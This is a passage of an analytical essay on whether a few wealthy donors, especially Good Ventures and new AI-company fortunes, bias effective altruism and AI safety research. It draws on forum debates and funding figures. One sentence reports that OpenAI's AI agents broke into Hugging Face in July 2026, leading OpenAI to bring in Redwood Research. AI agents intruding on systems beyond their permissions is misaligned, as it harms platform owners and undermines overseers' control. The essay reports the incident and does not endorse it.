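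The commenter titotal defended Thorstad by pointing out that Thorstad had written around a hundred articles against effective altruist positions, with plenty of criticism of the positions themselves. Chappell replied that a good post on existential risk didn't entitle Thorstad to cast aspersions when he turned to economics. Titotal's point answers anyone who thinks Thorstad only speculates about his opponents' psychology, but Thorstad's work on existential risk doesn't show that institutional reform deserves more money.

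Earlier in the thread, Jacobine listed four of Thorstad's previous posts on the institutional critique. Mathers thought that at most one of them answered Chappell's complaint. He read Thorstad as arguing in another that mass movements against oppression have done a lot of good, so it would be suspicious if they had suddenly stopped doing good. Mathers thought this was a good point, but said it didn't help anyone decide which reforms to fund.

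### Influence, bias and mistaken priorities

People in the thread often didn't distinguish between the claims that donors have influence, that the influence is biased, and that the movement's priorities are wrong. A donor can have a lot of influence and use it well. A biased person can still pick the right cause by luck, and wrong priorities can result from honest mistakes rather than bias.

The claim about influence depends only on the first two premises, which nobody in the thread seriously disputed. Jacobs, in *Are billionaire philanthropists effective in their altruism*, says that effective altruists are largely at the mercy of "the people who hold the purse strings". The movement also influences donors. In a quotation published by Philosophy News, MacAskill said it would be really good if he could help persuade very rich people to fund AI safety and bed nets instead of buying yachts.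 Donors may therefore have got some of their priorities from the movement. But donors choose which advisers to trust, and Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas shows that they can still overrule those advisers.

The first premise may become less true. *The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* discusses a prediction that wealth from AI will bring tens of billions of dollars a year into philanthropy, and Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, writes about the new billionaires from the AI company Anthropic. More donors would make the movement less dependent on one couple, but not necessarily less biased, because donors with shares in AI companies would all have a reason to think well of those companies.

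Jason didn't find the argument for a significant conflict of interest very convincing for one random billionaire, or for Tuna and Moskovitz in particular, but he found it stronger for billionaires as a group. This makes sense, because individual quirks tend to cancel out in a large group while shared interests don't. The distinction also limits what Thorstad can infer about effective altruism, which has relied on one or two main donors, because a tendency among thousands of billionaires is weak evidence about any two of them.

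The evidence for the third premise, that rich people go easy on the system that enriched them, is mixed even for the rich as a class. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gilded Giving 2026* that philanthropy has become part of how many very wealthy Americans defend their wealth. Yet their own institute has a grant from a foundation, the Wallace Global Fund. Peter Buffett, who runs a foundation that his father Warren created, has attacked what he calls the "charitable-industrial complex", as Common Dreams (2013) reported. And Sommer complains that more and more of his colleagues in philanthropy reject the market economy. But Buffett didn't make the fortune behind his foundation, and people who work in philanthropy usually didn't make the money they help give away. Thorstad's premise is more plausible for founders who are giving away their own money, like Moskovitz.

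Mathers guessed that Tuna and Moskovitz had pulled the movement to the left on several issues. Open Philanthropy funded work against mass incarceration and for somewhat left-leaning economic policy when most effective altruists weren't very interested in either. More recently, other forum users had complained that it wouldn't fund anything that looked right-wing. The grants are good evidence against the idea that these donors avoid institutional reform altogether, but weaker evidence against Thorstad's premise, because prison reform does very little to threaten a software billionaire's interests. A better test would be whether the couple fund campaigns for wealth taxes or for limits on foundations, but nobody in the thread offered evidence about that.

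The order of events is also a problem for Thorstad. MacAskill and Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities, in 2009, two years before Tuna and Moskovitz set up Good Ventures. Effective altruists were already looking for cheap, measurable ways to help poor people, so these donors can't have caused that preference. They may have chosen the movement because it suited them, in which case their money strengthened an existing tendency.

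Common Dreams' report on Buffett, which described philanthropists as constantly demanding proof of "return on investment", also supports the fourth premise. Srinivasan thought that effective altruists talked like this too, and that people in Silicon Valley liked hearing that AI was the most important cause because it made their own work seem enormously important. But some of the movement's main tools came from health economics, which uses quality-adjusted life years to combine the length and quality of life in one number, and from medical research, which has long used randomised trials. The FTX Future Fund's very fast grantmaking looks more like a habit carried over from a trading business. Whether a borrowed method is bad depends on the field. Counting lives saved per dollar, for example, works well for bed nets but much less well for a political campaign.

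Chappell's demand for first-order arguments applies mainly to the claim that the priorities are wrong. Evidence of bias can't show that they are wrong, though it can be a reason to check them more carefully. Freiman thinks the critics have the burden of proof. He says GiveWell will save more than 200,000 lives with $2 billion in donations, and that critics need to show that spending the money on anti-capitalist politics would have done more good.

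Crary would reject this test, because she thinks it is confused to judge efforts at social change by their measurable effects. But she also makes claims about effects. For example, she says that improving conditions on factory farms might help the industry survive, though she admits that it might instead hasten the industry's end. Evidence about what happened after past reforms would help settle that question.

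Freiman can easily argue that bed nets do more good than revolution, but this leaves open whether more modest reforms would do more good than bed nets. He himself suggests reforms that might do a lot of good if voters would accept them, such as replacing the current Social Security system with real retirement saving and avoiding price controls on drugs. He expects these to speed up growth and medical research, which would benefit future generations. A donor who took the institutional critique seriously could end up funding policies that Crary and Srinivasan would probably hate.

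## Whether a few funders shape research, including AI safety

When donors pay for research, their preferences matter because other people rely on the results. Thorstad discusses this outside the billionaire series, in Part 1 of *Epistemics*, which he posted in April 2023. He thinks effective altruists' money distorts research in three ways. It buys prestige, for example through institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, which makes some authors and topics look more serious. It draws scholars toward topics such as existential risk and AI safety by funding research-only jobs. It also skews published opinion toward what funders like.

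The last of these can happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose 100 researchers are evenly split on whether AI could cause human extinction. If a funder supports 40 of the believers and 20 of the doubters, the believers will publish about twice as much, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Thorstad calls the post a sketch and doesn't try to measure any of these effects. He overstates the case when he says that AI safety rose up research agendas "simply because" it was more likely to get funding. Governments now pay for it too, including through a US programme for university research on controlling and understanding AI. Every funder favours some topics, so the important question is whether these donors choose worse than other funders would.

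### How much of the money comes from one place

The most detailed recent figures are in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the funding platform Manifund last updated on 1 November. Many of these figures are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
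| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving's share is about 72% for 2025 and 54% for 2026. Haimes's separately compiled figures for 2024 give about 76%. The 2026 share is the least certain, because Coefficient's $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, including biological ones. If a quarter of it went to risks other than AI, the share would be about 47%. The table also counts some money twice when one funder gives to another, and it leaves out most government funding and AI companies' own research.

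Tuna and Moskovitz's influence extends beyond Coefficient. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, in which Tallinn had previously been the only funder. The table shows that one couple dominates philanthropic funding for AI safety, but not whether their money has made the research better or worse.

### Which projects get the money

The clearest evidence that the donors' own preferences matter is from 2024, when Good Ventures stopped funding several areas that Open Philanthropy had supported, including the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and whether AI systems could have moral status. Moskovitz explained on the forum that money wasn't the only constraint, since controversial grants also used up the couple's time, energy and reputation. In the thread Jacobine started, Jason said that the withdrawal from parts of animal welfare had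 not been a model of transparent reasoning.

Good Ventures' funding choices also affected some AI policy work. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, confirmed in *lukeprog's quick takes* in late 2024 that Good Ventures didn't think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. He said Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such work to other donors. A commenter replied that these donors turned down most recommendations, and guessed that Good Ventures still accounted for at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, especially for his own team.

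The commenter's figure looks too high for more recent years. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that over $200 million came from other donors in 2025, out of a total of just over $1 billion. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported, when Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, that its outside donors had until then given mostly to global health. So in AI safety, a refusal by Good Ventures probably matters more than one would expect from the overall figures.

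In a post asking new donors to enter the field, Coefficient Giving said it could typically recommend AI safety grants to them that were two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal grants of Good Ventures, its main donor. One reason it gave was that Good Ventures is badly placed to support some areas and organisations. But the post was meant to attract donors, and part of the difference comes from the general benefits of having more funders, such as a broader coalition behind AI safety.

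Projects also miss out because funders lack staff or money. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, Benjamin Todd pointed out that Open Philanthropy had too few staff to find every small new organisation, individual researcher or urgent project. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given out more than $19 million in a round meant for $5 million to $15 million, and still couldn't fill all the gaps. A rejected applicant often can't tell whether the donors disliked the idea or the staff were too busy to look at it properly.

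### What applicants think funders want

Donors can influence research without rejecting any proposals if people don't propose work they expect donors to reject. Jason thought this effect was obvious and would occur even if those expectations were wrong. He said there was evidence on the forum that people thought being "right-coded" (seeming politically right-wing) was a liability with Good Ventures.

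That is evidence about what people believe, and at least one of the beliefs was exaggerated. Someone had claimed that Good Ventures avoided any policy work slightly right of centre. Muehlhauser said the real limits were fuzzy but much looser than that, and that many of its grantees worked with Republicans. He also said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for right-of-centre work on catastrophic AI risk. By his account, his team had searched for years and found only a few good enough proposals.

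His critic thought the funders had partly caused the shortage, because their earlier choices had kept them from meeting people who could do such work. Both could be right, since a conservative who expects a rejection won't found an organisation, and the grantmaker then sees few good proposals and concludes that money isn't the problem. Counting applications can't settle this, because it leaves out the people who never applied. A survey of people who considered applying and decided against it would be more useful.

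Funders also shape proposals openly. Since September 2026, Coefficient Giving has published a list of AI safety organisations it would like people to start, with funding that can exceed $200 million. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of the team is proud that its grantmakers encouraged grantees to bring them bigger plans. Open requests are less troubling than leaving applicants to guess what the funder wants, but researchers with other ideas still have to look elsewhere.

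### Which careers and organisations survive

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund shows how much a field can depend on one donor. One forum user remembers that AI safety funding perhaps doubled while the fund was open, and that many people left jobs where they had been earning money to donate. The user recalls that the money then vanished. This left more people competing for roughly the old budget. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for replacement funding, but it also raised its standard for new longtermist grants.

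Nobody seems to have published a full count of the projects that closed, and the same forum user admitted it was hard to estimate how many people had made costly career changes. The episode is also weak evidence about bias, because the money disappeared through fraud, regardless of the research's merits. A government that suddenly cut a research budget could do similar damage.

Dependence on Good Ventures is steadier but deeper. Epoch AI, one of the main sources of public data on AI progress, lists more than $34 million from Coefficient between March 2025 and October 2026 on its *Funders* page, including one grant of $22.7 million. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, is getting more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that OpenAI brought in Redwood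 after its AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood could hardly have grown so large without a rich donor, and an investigator funded by Coefficient is more independent of OpenAI than one funded by OpenAI itself.

Individuals have also lost an alternative funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. Manifund reports that the fund used to make 100 to 200 mostly small grants a year, made only 20 in 2025, and closed in August 2026. A successor fund has opened, but much of the small-grant work has moved to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has made almost 1,300 grants worth $9.15 million. Coefficient supplied about a third of the $71 million BlueDot says it has raised, and in September Coefficient handed BlueDot its own programme for people changing careers. Someone entering AI safety today may therefore depend on one couple's money even when dealing with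 several organisations.

Some funders have spread grant decisions across more people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives around 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants. Lightcone Commons, a new platform that expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round, uses 15 part-time evaluators. This makes any one donor's quirks matter less, though many of the evaluators come from the same few communities.

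### Whether grantees feel free to criticise

Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with basic premises of its work, including the premise that AI poses a catastrophic risk. A colleague of his also collected examples of staff and grantees criticising AI companies, though the list wrongly included two journalists at Future Perfect, which Open Philanthropy had never funded. But criticising an AI company is quite different from criticising the people who pay your salary. The commenter who argued with Muehlhauser agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics, but guessed that this was much less true of Good Ventures and that someone who criticised Moskovitz publicly could lose a grant.

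That exchange includes no public example of Good Ventures punishing a critic. But people who feared retaliation would have a reason to keep quiet, so the lack of examples doesn't prove much. The nearest case on record involves a different funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which withdrew a grant recommendation in October 2026 because of a researcher's public statements. The fund called them "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". This shows that researchers can lose money because of what they say, though the fund didn't say that this researcher had criticised a donor.

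It isn't clear whether the pressure on opinion would make people more or less alarmed about AI. Thorstad worries that donors' money makes them too alarmed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, seems to think that effective altruists sound too mild because they worry about what they can say in polite company. Muehlhauser replied that his private view had long been close to Yudkowsky's, and that they differed mainly in how confident they thought anyone could be.

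Thorstad's own career is evidence that critics can get money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for his work on "What power-seeking theorems do not show", a paper that criticises mathematical arguments for expecting AI systems to seek power. Tallinn, whose main concern is the risk from AI, was therefore funding criticism of one of the arguments for his own cause. *CV Thorstad* also lists two grants from effective altruist organisations in 2023, $24,460 for a diversity programme and £20,000 for an event, but neither was for criticism. Thorstad also asked for help on Manifund with his blog, *Reflective Altruism*, which then cost him only about $550 a year to run.

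Funders have also offered prizes for opposing views. *Epistemics* cites a $1.5 million prize for short arguments about AI risk as an example of distortion. This was probably the Future Fund's 2022 contest, which offered its largest prizes for arguments that would greatly change the fund's estimates in either direction. Such a contest attracts people to the topic without favouring one answer. The fund collapsed before the deadline, but Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes. One of its two top prizes went to an essay arguing that investors don't expect transformative AI soon, and the other to an essay rejecting an evolutionary argument for AI catastrophe.

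This evidence counts against the idea that donors simply buy agreement, but it is weaker for junior researchers, who don't have a university post to fall back on and may need money from the same funder again next year.

#### Why Thorstad's papers had little effect

Funding a critic doesn't oblige anyone to act on the criticism. A reader of Thorstad's December 2024 update complained that organisations such as Open Philanthropy had barely responded to his papers, including one in the leading journal *Ethics*. One of Thorstad's main points is that calculations of the value of longtermist work should account for the risks humanity would still face afterwards, and the reader had seen no new calculations that did so.

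Donor influence could explain this, since an organisation funded by longtermist donors has little reason to recheck the case for longtermism. Another possible explanation is that many people who work on AI safety don't think the case for it depends on the far future. If $1 billion reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.01 percentage points, it would save an expected 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive today. At $5,000 per life, a malaria charity would save 200,000 with the same money. Thorstad's argument about later centuries doesn't affect this comparison, although nobody knows whether $1 billion would reduce the risk that much.

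The papers are also long and technical. After the 2023 *Blog update*, one reader suggested that effective altruists should pay for plainer summaries of academic criticism. Thorstad blamed the shortage of good critiques on academic prestige, because philosophers gain more from writing about feminism or Marxism than from writing about what those views imply for effective altruism. He has since added that journals often reject his critiques because referees think the views he criticises are too weak to discuss, which is almost the opposite of donors buying academic respect for an idea.

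### Money from AI companies

The next donors got their wealth from the companies that AI safety researchers study. The OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI after the company restructured in October 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He said employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match them.

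Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, put the total at perhaps $400 billion in *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 discussion in Asterisk, a magazine that Coefficient helps fund. Spending 10% of that each year would come to $40 billion, roughly five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Berger stressed that both numbers were very uncertain. Rob Reich, another panelist, noted that rich people have tended to give away only 1% to 1.5% a year, and he expected much of the money to sit in donor-advised funds. But he thought it might come faster because donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have little reason to wait.

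This wealth creates a more direct conflict of interest than Moskovitz's Facebook shares do. Suppose a safety group finds a dangerous flaw in one of Anthropic's models. Publishing the finding could delay a release and lower the company's value, which would shrink the fortune that pays for the group's next grant. The group can recognize this even if the donor never complains. The donor may have joined the company out of concern about AI risk and want to hear bad news, but outsiders can't easily check that.

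The OpenAI Foundation is the hardest case. One of OpenAI's co-founders runs the foundation's work on AI safety and resilience. As of 1 November 2026, the foundation offered researchers no way to apply and hadn't published a list of the more than $130 million in grants it was finalising in June. It does badly by Jason's test, under which conflicts matter most when outsiders can't check a decision. Publishing the list, with reasons for the grants, would help.

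The older donors have had this conflict too. Anthropic's May 2021 announcement of its first large funding round named Tallinn as the lead investor and also listed Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic. Funders that get all or most of their money from these four accounted for about 85% of the 2025 giving in the table above. Some of the four investors may have sold or donated their shares since, but the field has depended for years on people with a stake in an AI company.

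Several funders have tried to limit the problem. Coefficient said in October 2026 that when it and Good Ventures invest in AI and biosecurity companies, the shares will go to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its AI policy grants can't raise the value of anything it owns. It expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees and has more than a dozen donors. New donors could also sell their shares before funding research on their old employer, which would remove most of their financial interest but not their loyalty to former colleagues.

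The new money makes funding less concentrated in one sense. Coefficient's share falls in 2026 even though it plans to give far more than before, and Berger expects well under half of the new AI wealth to be given on Coefficient's advice. A researcher whom Good Ventures turns down will have more funders to apply to. But many of the new funders' fortunes depend on the same two companies. The technology news site TNW argued in September 2026 that independent scrutiny of AI was starting to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. A fall in AI share prices could cut many of these donors' budgets at once, so a research group with five funders might be less secure than it looks.
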